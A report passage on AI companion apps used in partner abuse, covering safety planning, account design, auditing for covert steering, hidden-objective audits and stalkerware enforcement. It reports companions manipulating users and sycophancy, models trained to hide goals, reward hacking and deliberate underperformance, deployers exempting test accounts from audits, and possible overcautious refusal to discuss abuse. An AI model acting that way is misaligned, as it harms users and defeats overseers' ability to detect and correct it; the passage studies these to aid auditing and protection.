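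Later studies of clinics have focused on how consultations work. In *Is my phone hacked?*, Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019) considered what happens when consultants discover spyware or other weaknesses, and what role the consultants play. *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* draws on interviews with consultants at three clinics and transcripts from one of them. The researchers identified five ways clients' stress reactions affect a session and redesigned the procedure to account for them. A better session could well help a client, but neither study appears to have measured whether clients were safer months later.

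Clinics are also hard to expand. Scheduling alone took the New York team many hours a week, and a guide to an app's settings can go out of date when the company moves a menu. AI companion companies could save consultants some of this work by showing every signed-in device, linked email address and recent change on one page.

### Why safety planning comes first

An abuser who loses access learns that his partner has noticed him, and may guess that she is preparing to leave. He also loses information that helped him control her. If he can no longer read her messages, he may follow her, question the children or threaten her until she lets him back in. Jadhav and colleagues cite earlier research which found that stalkers may escalate when their methods fail. Havron and colleagues warn that blocking digital abuse could lead to physical violence.

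Safety planning means working out how the abuser might react to a change and how the person will respond, ideally with help from someone trained in domestic abuse. A paralegal told Havron and colleagues that in some cases it would be "advantageous to leave the spyware on", while in others the client would want it gone immediately.

If Marta signs out Paul's tablet, he may be in the next room when the password prompt appears. She might do better to arrange somewhere to stay, leave, and then sign him out. Until then, she could keep chatting to the companion about her day at work so that he sees nothing unusual.

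She may also want evidence. The clinic discussed with clients whether to photograph suspicious apps and logins before removing them, and several clients planned to use the consultants' findings in court. A photograph can also be dangerous if the abuser looks through her phone, so a lawyer or case worker might keep it for her.

Waiting is risky because Paul can keep reading Marta's chats while she plans, so she shouldn't make the plan with her companion. If she told it she wanted to leave, it might try to help by drafting a list of what to pack and whom to call, and the app would save the list where Paul could read it. It would be safer for the companion to warn her early on that someone else may be able to see the chat, and suggest that she contact a support service from another device.

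The advice to plan for safety before making technical changes rests on practitioners' judgement. Nobody appears to have compared people who planned first with people who changed their passwords straight away. Such a trial would be hard to justify if the researchers expected one group to be in more danger. The advice is still convincing because, unlike a violent reaction, a delay of a few days can often be undone.

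### Whom would extra steps deter?

Designers often add "friction", extra steps such as a waiting period or a second password. Friction deters only people who are unwilling to spend the time. *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) gives some idea of who these people might be. It combines seven projects from 2018 to 2021 in which 152 abusive partners, in programmes that try to stop people abusing their partners, talked about their use of technology.

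They disclosed sending hurtful or threatening messages most often (56 cases), followed by destroying devices (43) and surveillance (27). Bellini warns against using these figures to measure how common each kind of abuse is. People admitted to what the group would tolerate, and only two disclosed sharing intimate images.

Some participants described acting on impulse. One spoke of a "red mist", and another said he was jealous and not thinking straight when he installed tracking software after losing custody of his son. A waiting period might have stopped him, if his account is true. But Bellini treats such stories partly as excuses, and someone who says he lost control may have planned what he did. One man claimed he had destroyed his ex-partner's laptop once, then admitted in a later session to destroying several.

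Others were methodical. One sent a threat when he knew his ex-partner would be on her lunch break. Another, annoyed that his wife hadn't answered his calls, put the family on a location-sharing app and considered the "problem solved". A second password wouldn't deter someone like him for long, because he could ask her for it and treat a refusal as suspicious.

A warning might not shame an abuser either. Several participants said they were protecting their families, including one who kept his partner off social media because it was "not safe out there". If an app asked him to confirm that he had a good reason to read his partner's chats, he would probably say yes and believe it.

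Friction may be more useful for people who are trying to stop. One participant said he often thought about contacting a woman he wasn't supposed to contact, because "the phone is just there". A delay could give him time to think again.

Locking out an abuser could also redirect the abuse. One man described leaving the house during an argument and continuing it by phone, which he thought was better than "smashing plates again". He may have been trying to look restrained, but a designer can't assume that an abuser who gives up on an app will do nothing instead.

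The participants had all entered a programme, where they had reasons to seem reformed, and some boasted of impossible technical feats. Nobody tested a delay or an extra password on them. Bellini supports, at most, the conclusion that such obstacles might stop some impulsive snooping but would do much less against a patient partner who lives in the same home.

### An account Paul can pay for but not read

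Levy and Schneier ask designers to treat involuntary disclosure as a fault even when nobody meant to pry. In one of their examples, an internet-connected scale sent the weight of a man's secret lover to his partner's phone. The scale's makers had evidently assumed that anyone who used it would be willing to share their weight with the household. Levy and Schneier don't offer designers a checklist, because no list could protect a product against every threat within a family.

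They also want designers to allow for people who share a home but want different things, and who change their minds. Many couples share accounts to save money or show trust, and a product that banned sharing would annoy them and push them to swap passwords. A companion could let Marta show Paul one conversation without giving him the rest, and let her stop sharing it later.

The measures below apply this advice to the companion that Paul pays for. None has outcome evidence.

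| Measure | What Paul loses | What he can still do | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without reading rights | Access to the chats through the account he pays for | Cancel the subscription or demand her phone | Practitioners' judgement |
| List of active sessions | Unnoticed access from his own tablet | Read the chats on her phone | Technical effect in other accounts |
| History of persona changes | The ability to edit the companion without leaving a record | Deny that he made the edit | Practitioners' judgement on keeping records |
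| Private deletion | Messages she removes before he reads them | Keep screenshots of what he has already seen | Technical effect for memories, but not for secrecy |
| Discreet way out | Knowledge of her new account | Find it by searching her phone | Practitioners' judgement |

The company could give the person who pays and the person who uses the companion separate roles. Paul would get a receipt and a button to cancel, while Marta would sign in with her own email address and passcode. If he stopped paying, she would move to a free version and keep her history, so he couldn't use the bill to threaten her. Clinics check who owns and pays for a client's devices and plans because they regard this as a risk, but nobody seems to have tested separate roles in a companion.

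The arrangement depends on Marta setting up her own login. When Paul buys a subscription, the app could offer to send it to her as a gift invitation, though he could ignore the offer and set everything up himself. The app also shouldn't assume that each phone has one user. Kleidermacher and colleagues report a survey in which 73% of smartphone users in India shared a phone with someone in their household, compared with 8% in Japan. A separate passcode for the app would help people who share a phone with someone they trust, but a controlling partner might ask what the user is hiding.

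Showing active sessions is the measure best supported by technical evidence, since existing device and login lists helped the New York clinic spot unfamiliar or hostile devices for 12 clients. A companion could show each signed-in device and when it last opened the chats. Before Marta signs a device out, the app should warn her that the device's owner will probably notice.

If Marta opens her companion on her sister's phone, Paul will see that phone in the list too. The app can't hide it from only him, because he and Marta use the same login. Marta would be safer using a different account on her sister's phone.

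A persona history that records the exact wording, time and device of every change would help Marta recognise Paul's edits and give her something to show a lawyer. This follows the clinic's practice of recording a problem before fixing it, though no study has tested such a history in an AI companion.

The history is useful as evidence only if Paul can't erase it. But a permanent history would preserve things Marta wanted to remove, such as a memory that she has a secret savings account. The company could keep a permanent history of instructions about how the companion should behave, but let users fully delete facts about themselves. Paul could exploit this by writing his lies as facts, then deleting them. That seems a smaller risk than keeping a record of Marta's savings, which could hurt her as soon as he read it.

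**Private deletion.** Marta should be able to remove one message or memory from every device without a confirmation email or a "message deleted" label. Removing a few items is less conspicuous than emptying the account. Jarin and colleagues found that deletion reduces leakage but doesn't stop it, so the company would also have to remove anything it had inferred from the deleted text.

Silent deletion would also help Paul destroy evidence, as some abusers have done with their partners' journals. The company could keep deleted chats for a few weeks and restore them on request, but a court or a thief might obtain them in that time. Because people confide in the product, it is probably better to delete chats permanently and advise users to keep evidence elsewhere.

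Marta may not be able to move her existing account to a new email address discreetly. Companies normally notify the old address to protect users from theft, and her old address is Paul's. If the company stopped sending that notice, someone who borrowed Marta's phone for a minute could steal her account without her knowing.

She could avoid the problem by starting a second account on a device he can't check and leaving the first one as it is. The new companion wouldn't have her old chats, but she could describe the old companion's character to it and share only what she chose to. The company shouldn't suggest the new account to her old one, link the two through her phone number or send a "welcome back" message. She could keep using the old companion for small talk until a support worker helped her decide when it was safe to stop.

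## Can audits and penalties expose and deter hidden control?

Marta can't read the instructions the company gives her companion, so she is unlikely to find out whether it is steering her. An independent auditor might find out, and the risk of a penalty might deter the company from steering her at all. How much an auditor learns depends mostly on access. Anyone with a phone can study what an app shows its users, but the company holds the instructions, the logs and usually the model.

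| Method | What an auditor can find | What an auditor will miss |
|---|---|---|
| App walkthrough | What a new user sees, such as sign-up questions, notices and pleas to stay | Anything on the servers, or anything that appears only after months of use |
| Policy review | What the company says it may do | Whether it does it |
| Network traffic analysis | Which other companies the app contacts, and whether it sends data unencrypted | What the company does with the data, or who reads it on another device |
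| Paired test conversations | A difference in how the companion treats two groups of accounts | Rare behaviour, and the reason for any difference |
| Inspection of instructions and update logs | A written instruction to steer users, and when someone added it | Steering that comes from the model's training |
| Search for hidden objectives | An aim that someone trained into the model | An instruction added afterwards, or an edit to one account |

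### Auditing from outside

Walkthroughs are easy to run and repeat, and the survey by Brigham and colleagues shows how much they can reveal. But a researcher with a new account sees only how a companion treats new users. If a company programmed its companions to plead only with people who had subscribed for a year, a walkthrough with a new account would miss the pleading.

Policy reviews are better at finding gaps than at finding misconduct. McGlynn and colleagues read the public documents for ChatGPT, Grok, Character AI and Replika. Character AI forbids users from grooming or sexual harassment, but the researchers found no public document on what its characters should do when a role play turns abusive. xAI, which develops Grok, reported testing whether the model would help with serious crimes, but its documents gave no sign that the tests had included stalking. Neither gap proves that the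 company ignored the problem. Companies sometimes admit weaknesses themselves. Replika concedes that training its model to object to discriminatory behaviour has worked "reasonably well in short contexts", which offers little assurance to someone who has used it for a year.

Auditors can analyse network traffic by recording what an app sends over the internet. Maier and colleagues captured traffic from parental control apps, some of which sent children's data without proper encryption. The method works less well for companion apps, which have to send each message to the company to get a reply. The traffic looks the same whether the company then deletes the message or sells it. Recording can still reveal an advertising tracker, but not that Paul is reading Marta's chats on his tablet while her phone works normally.

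### How many conversations are enough?

Paired test conversations are the best way for an outsider to detect steering. Suppose an auditor suspects that a company tells its companions to discourage users from seeing friends, but only when a subscription is about to lapse. The auditor could open two groups of accounts that differ only in their renewal date and have an AI model play the users. In every conversation, the user mentions plans to see a friend on Saturday, and the auditor counts how often the companion argues against it in each group.

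Some companions will do this without any instruction, so the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the true rate is 5% in the ordinary group and 8% in the group whose subscriptions are about to lapse. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of conversations needed in each group is then:

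n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.065 × 0.935) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92))² ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square roots measure how much the counts would vary by chance, and 0.065 is the average of the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences are expensive to detect:

| Rate in the ordinary group | Rate in the suspect group | Conversations needed per group |
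|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |
| 5% | 13% | About 200 |
| 5% | 8% | About 1,060 |
| 5% | 6.5% | About 3,780 |

De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 200 times on each app, which was enough to detect tactics that appeared in a third of replies but not to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 8%. For a company that handles a million relevant conversations a day, that rise would mean 30,000 more each day in which a companion talks someone out of seeing a friend. A real campaign could easily be this rare, since the secretly persuasive chatbot that Velez and colleagues built raised its topic in only about 3.4% of conversations.

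An auditor can use AI to play users and run 2,120 short conversations cheaply. Long relationships are harder to test, because 1,060 messages to one companion are not 1,060 independent tests. To learn how companions treat people after six months, an auditor has to keep hundreds of accounts active for that long. The auditor should also decide in advance what to count, because checking 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm on average, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

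A deployer might also recognise the test accounts, perhaps because they all joined in the same week and write in the same style, and exempt them from the hidden control. If the auditor finds a difference, the company can say it came from training and nobody intended it. Someone has to look inside the company to establish whether that is true.

### Reading the instructions and the update log

A written instruction to discourage friendships would be very strong evidence of covert steering. Some companies publish at least part of the instructions they give their models. xAI's published instructions for Grok require it to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to commit certain crimes but also to "assume good intent". McGlynn and colleagues consider this a poor fit for abuse, where the requests are often subtle and the behaviour escalates gradually. They could make this criticism because xAI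 published the instructions, but an outsider can't confirm that the company uses the published text or that every account gets the same one. An inspector with access to the servers could check both.

An auditor with full access to the instructions would still have missed one of the best-documented cases of a chatbot changing its manner. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published principles included the instruction "Don't be sycophantic." McGlynn and colleagues summarise OpenAI's explanation, which is that training had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as users' thumbs-up ratings.

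OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later, OpenAI began to reverse it.

An update log would have helped an inspector here by showing what changed and when. The inspector could then run paired conversations with the old and new versions. OpenAI had no secret aim, and the change was obvious enough for users to complain within days, but a company that wanted to steer people could make a smaller change and leave it in place.

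### Searching a model for a hidden aim

A company could also train the model to pursue an aim and not disclose it. The instructions would then look harmless, so an auditor would have to examine the model itself.

Researchers practise auditing by hiding an aim in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the aim was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model had also been trained to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found it, according to a summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection rate, and the teams knew they were looking for something.

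Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat many times, so they replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was secretly steering conversations towards an emotional connection so that the user would become attached. They trained in each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

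The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best added tool. That tool gave the model many pieces of unfinished text to continue outside the usual chat format, where it had less training in hiding the behaviour. Tools that examine the model's internal workings did worse than the best tools of this kind.

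The results for individual behaviours are more relevant to companions than the averages are. The investigator could reliably detect the model that sought attachment just by chatting with it, because the behaviour appeared in its ordinary replies. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed that behaviour, and none of the internal tools helped. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation did work. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator where to look. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

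Audits can fairly easily catch a companion that tries to make everyone dependent, but one that behaves differently with a few chosen people is much harder to catch. Anyone who wanted to steer a journalist or a politician's husband would build the selective kind.

Real audits could succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers used it, and the best models of late 2026 would probably find more. But success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models being audited, from an average of 51.3% across tools for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real company's model would resemble. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that had nothing hidden.

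Human auditors may have been better than automated ones, at least until recently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and concludes that people were still the best at detecting them. The exercise used ten models and one team of auditors, too few to calculate how often auditors succeed. Several techniques looked promising only after the auditors had learned which models were underperforming, information a real auditor never has.

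Most deployers would not need to train a hidden aim into a model, since giving the model an instruction costs less and is easier to undo. An auditor who received the model without the company's instructions could therefore search it thoroughly and still approve a companion that steers its users every day.

### One account among millions

Suppose a company, or a rogue employee, has added steering instructions to one account in 1,000. On a service with 21 million accounts, the number Character AI has in the US, that would be 21,000 accounts. An inspector who can open any account but doesn't know which ones to suspect has to choose at random.

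The chance that one random account is untouched is 0.999, so the chance that n random accounts are all untouched is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of including at least one targeted account, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

If the company had targeted one account in 1,000, an inspector who checked 1,000 accounts at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one targeted account. A 95% chance would require checking about 3,000 accounts, or about 300,000 if the company had targeted only one in 100,000. The size of the service makes almost no difference to these figures.

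An inspector could sample a targeted account and still miss the problem. If that happened half the time, the number of accounts to inspect would double to about 6,000. The inspector would also be reading the private settings, and perhaps the chats, of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. It would be better to have software compare the company's own instructions across every account and report any that differ. No person would need to open a chat, and the result wouldn't depend on which accounts were sampled. But the inspector would have to trust that the company had handed over all of its instructions.

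That comparison would miss Paul because he wrote in the user's part of Marta's account, which is supposed to differ between accounts, and didn't change the company's instructions. A random sample of 3,000 from 21 million accounts would have a 1 in 7,000 chance of including hers. Even if an inspector opened it and read "Marta exaggerates when she is tired, and Paul means well", they couldn't tell that this was abuse, because Marta could have written it herself after a row she felt bad about. The log would show only a familiar device, so the inspector would have to ask Marta, and any email asking her would go to Paul.

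A company can therefore pass an honest and thorough audit while a partner controls one of its companions. An auditor could test what the app would let Paul do rather than look for him. Two testers could open an account together and sign in on separate phones, and one could then rewrite the companion's backstory. They would record whether the other phone showed a notice, whether the app kept the old wording, and whether the second tester could remove the first without an alert. This would take an afternoon and expose nobody's private chats. No published audit of a companion appears to do this, although it is simpler than anything in *AuditBench*. The test would show how the safeguards work technically, but not whether they protect abused people.

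Marta would also need somewhere to complain. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, can fine companies but doesn't investigate individual complaints about online safety. McGlynn and colleagues propose a new regulator that could decide such complaints and award compensation. If it could also order a company to produce the history of one account, it could examine a single case that a company-wide audit is likely to miss, though Marta would still have to suspect something before she could complain.

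### Prosecuting a stalkerware seller

An audit won't deter companies if failing it has no consequences. No government seems to have punished a company for using an AI companion to covertly steer people, so the closest precedent is stalkerware, against which US authorities have used both criminal prosecution and consumer protection orders.

Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale, a Michigan company that sold software for secretly recording everything on another person's phone or computer. He advertised it as a way to catch a cheating partner and appeared in a promotional video. Federal investigators began examining his company and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*. That November, an agent posing as a marketer received advertising banners from Fleming, including one that read "#1 catch a cheater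 spy app". Days later, the agent posed as a woman who wanted to install the software on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help.

The maker of the stalkerware pcTattleTale pleaded guilty in January 2026, in the first successful US prosecution of a stalkerware operator since 2014. The judge gave him supervised release and a $5,000 fine, with no prison term to serve, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. The man convicted in 2014, who made an app called StealthGenie, also avoided prison but paid $500,000.

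Fleming's fine was about the price of 50 subscriptions at the $99.99 the agent paid. It comes to less than four cents for each of the more than 138,000 pcTattletale customers exposed in a May 2024 breach. Legal costs and a criminal record are punishments too, but the fine itself would hardly deter someone considering the same business.

The prosecution also came too late to take pcTattletale off the market. Fleming kept selling it for at least a year after the undercover agent first contacted him, and the company closed because of the hacker's breach, about 20 months before he pleaded guilty.

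The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used civil orders instead. Its 2019 settlement with Retina-X, the maker of three monitoring apps, barred the company from selling such apps unless it took steps to ensure that buyers used them legitimately. Buyers would have to state that they were monitoring a child, an employee or an adult who had agreed. In 2021 the FTC went further, banning SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business and ordering them to delete the data they had secretly collected.

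Such a ban is a stronger remedy than Fleming's fine because it stops a particular person from starting again under a new name, provided somebody checks. Deletion also helps the people who were spied on, unlike a fine paid to the government. The Retina-X condition is weaker, since an abuser can state that his partner agreed.

It is hard to tell whether any of this reduced supply. Eva Galperin of EFF told The Record that the market seems to be shrinking, citing the drop from 20 stalkerware products in 2021 to 17 in the 2025 test with AV-Comparatives. The conviction can't explain the drop, because it came later. The FTC's orders might explain some of it. But three products is a small change, the testers were choosing apps for a test rather than counting every product available, and investigators had more than 100 websites on their list in 2021. The count also doesn't measure how many people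 use each product.

Galperin expects the conviction to discourage operators in the United States, but many operators are abroad, out of reach of US authorities. She said she could count the companies that have faced consequences "using the fingers of one hand". Sellers have so far had little reason to worry about being caught or fined, and the certainty of being caught probably matters more to them than the size of the fine.

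Companion companies are in some ways easier to enforce against than stalkerware sellers. A large company with offices, investors and a place in the app stores can't easily vanish, and it has more to lose from a ban. But Fleming was an unusually easy target because he had advertised the crime. He admitted to selling a product that he knew people would use primarily to intercept communications in secret. Interception isn't the primary use of a companion that thousands of people talk to about their day, even if it also lets a partner read every word.

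### The FTC's questions to companion companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots work as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka, which runs Replika.

The FTC can demand information that outside auditors never see. It asked the companies how they make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and use or share personal information from conversations. The answers could show whether a company tested messages that keep people from leaving and what it decided after seeing the results.

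The inquiry is mainly about children and teenagers, however, and the published list of topics doesn't cover partners who sign in to an adult's account. The FTC is also conducting it as a study, under a legal power meant for broad research with no specific law enforcement purpose. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish a report sometime in 2027. He said that such studies usually take about five years, and that he had kept the list of companies short so that the report wouldn't be out of date when it was published.

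Ferguson wants to understand the market before he sues anyone. When he acts, he plans to rely on established rules against deception, unfairness and false advertising. Those rules would fit a case against a company that promised privacy and then sold its users' chats. They are harder to apply to covert steering, because a company that has promised nothing about its instructions may not have lied, and the FTC would then have to argue that the practice was unfair.

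Waiting gives companies time to build habits and revenue around whatever the report eventually criticises. But suing before understanding how companions work could lead to a loss in court and a precedent that protects the industry. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, said in a statement published by the FTC that the agency "should not hesitate to act" if further investigation shows that companies broke the law. In a separate investigation, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over recent safety incidents, as Maria Curi (2026) reported in Axios.

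### A proposed crime of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues, whose report comes from Durham and Swansea universities, don't want to wait for harm and then look for someone to blame. Their draft law for the UK would make it a crime to deploy a dangerous chatbot. A chatbot would count as dangerous if there was a substantial risk of its generating any of four kinds of content:

- content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user
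- certain illegal images, such as sexual deepfakes
- simulations of non-consensual sex, or of sex with a child under 13
- content that helps or encourages a user to commit a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, a list that includes coercive control

Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant harm or that harm occurred. A company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to deal with the risks, and a court could consider its testing, its enforcement of its own policies, how gradually it released the product and how it responded to problems. Individuals, including chief executives, could go to prison for up to five years. People harmed by a chatbot could also sue for damages or ask a court to stop the company.

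There are precedents for criminal liability without proof of intent. Drivers, dog owners and food sellers can already be convicted of endangering people, even if they didn't mean to. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures in place. McGlynn and colleagues argue that prosecutors could rarely find one senior manager with a guilty mind, because a company's choices about a chatbot are usually spread across so many people.

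The defence would also help auditors. Today a company has little reason to record the risks it noticed and ignored. If its managers could face prison unless they showed what they had tested, they would want good records, which a court or regulator could read.

One objection is that the offence is too vague. A chatbot with 50 million users will sooner or later contribute to serious harm to someone, however careful the company is, so almost any popular chatbot might count as dangerous. Whether the company had committed the offence would then depend on what a court thought was reasonable, which the company couldn't know in advance. McGlynn and colleagues could answer that food companies live with similar uncertainty, but agreed tests for food safety have been developed over a long time. A companion company can run the usual tests and still miss a problem because nobody has written the right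 test for it, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

The draft is also unclear about who must prove the defence. McGlynn and colleagues explain that the company would only have to produce enough evidence of its reasonable steps, after which prosecutors would have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. But under the draft's wording, it is a defence for the accused "to prove" those steps, which would normally put the burden on the company. That is a large difference for someone facing five years in prison. McGlynn and colleagues offer the wording to start a debate, and this part is easy to fix.

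A harder problem is that companies might respond to the threat of prison by making companions refuse to talk about violence or abuse at all, since that may be the safest option for them. Marta's only confidant would then give her a hotline number and refuse to say more. The offence also applies to anyone who creates or supplies a chatbot, so it could cover two researchers running a companion for nine colleagues as well as a company with millions of customers. A large company can pay lawyers to document its reasonable steps, but a hobbyist may give up. Ambrose argues that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in US states could create a patchwork of rules that complicates compliance without doing much to protect children. That criticism isn't aimed at the British proposal, which would be a single national law.

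Operators abroad would be as hard to reach as stalkerware sellers. The offence would probably change the behaviour of companies that already have compliance departments, but it would likely do little about an anonymous app run from another country.

The draft's most important limit for hidden control is that it covers only what a chatbot generates. If a company secretly told its companions to isolate users, and the isolation risked serious psychological harm, the offence could apply. Political steering and selling the chats probably wouldn't qualify. If Paul rewrote Marta's companion to help him control her, prosecutors could argue that the company had deployed something that assists coercive control. But if he only reads her messages, the chatbot generates nothing for him, and the company commits no offence, however easy it made his access. To cover that, lawmakers would need to add a duty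 to protect accounts from people who live with the user.
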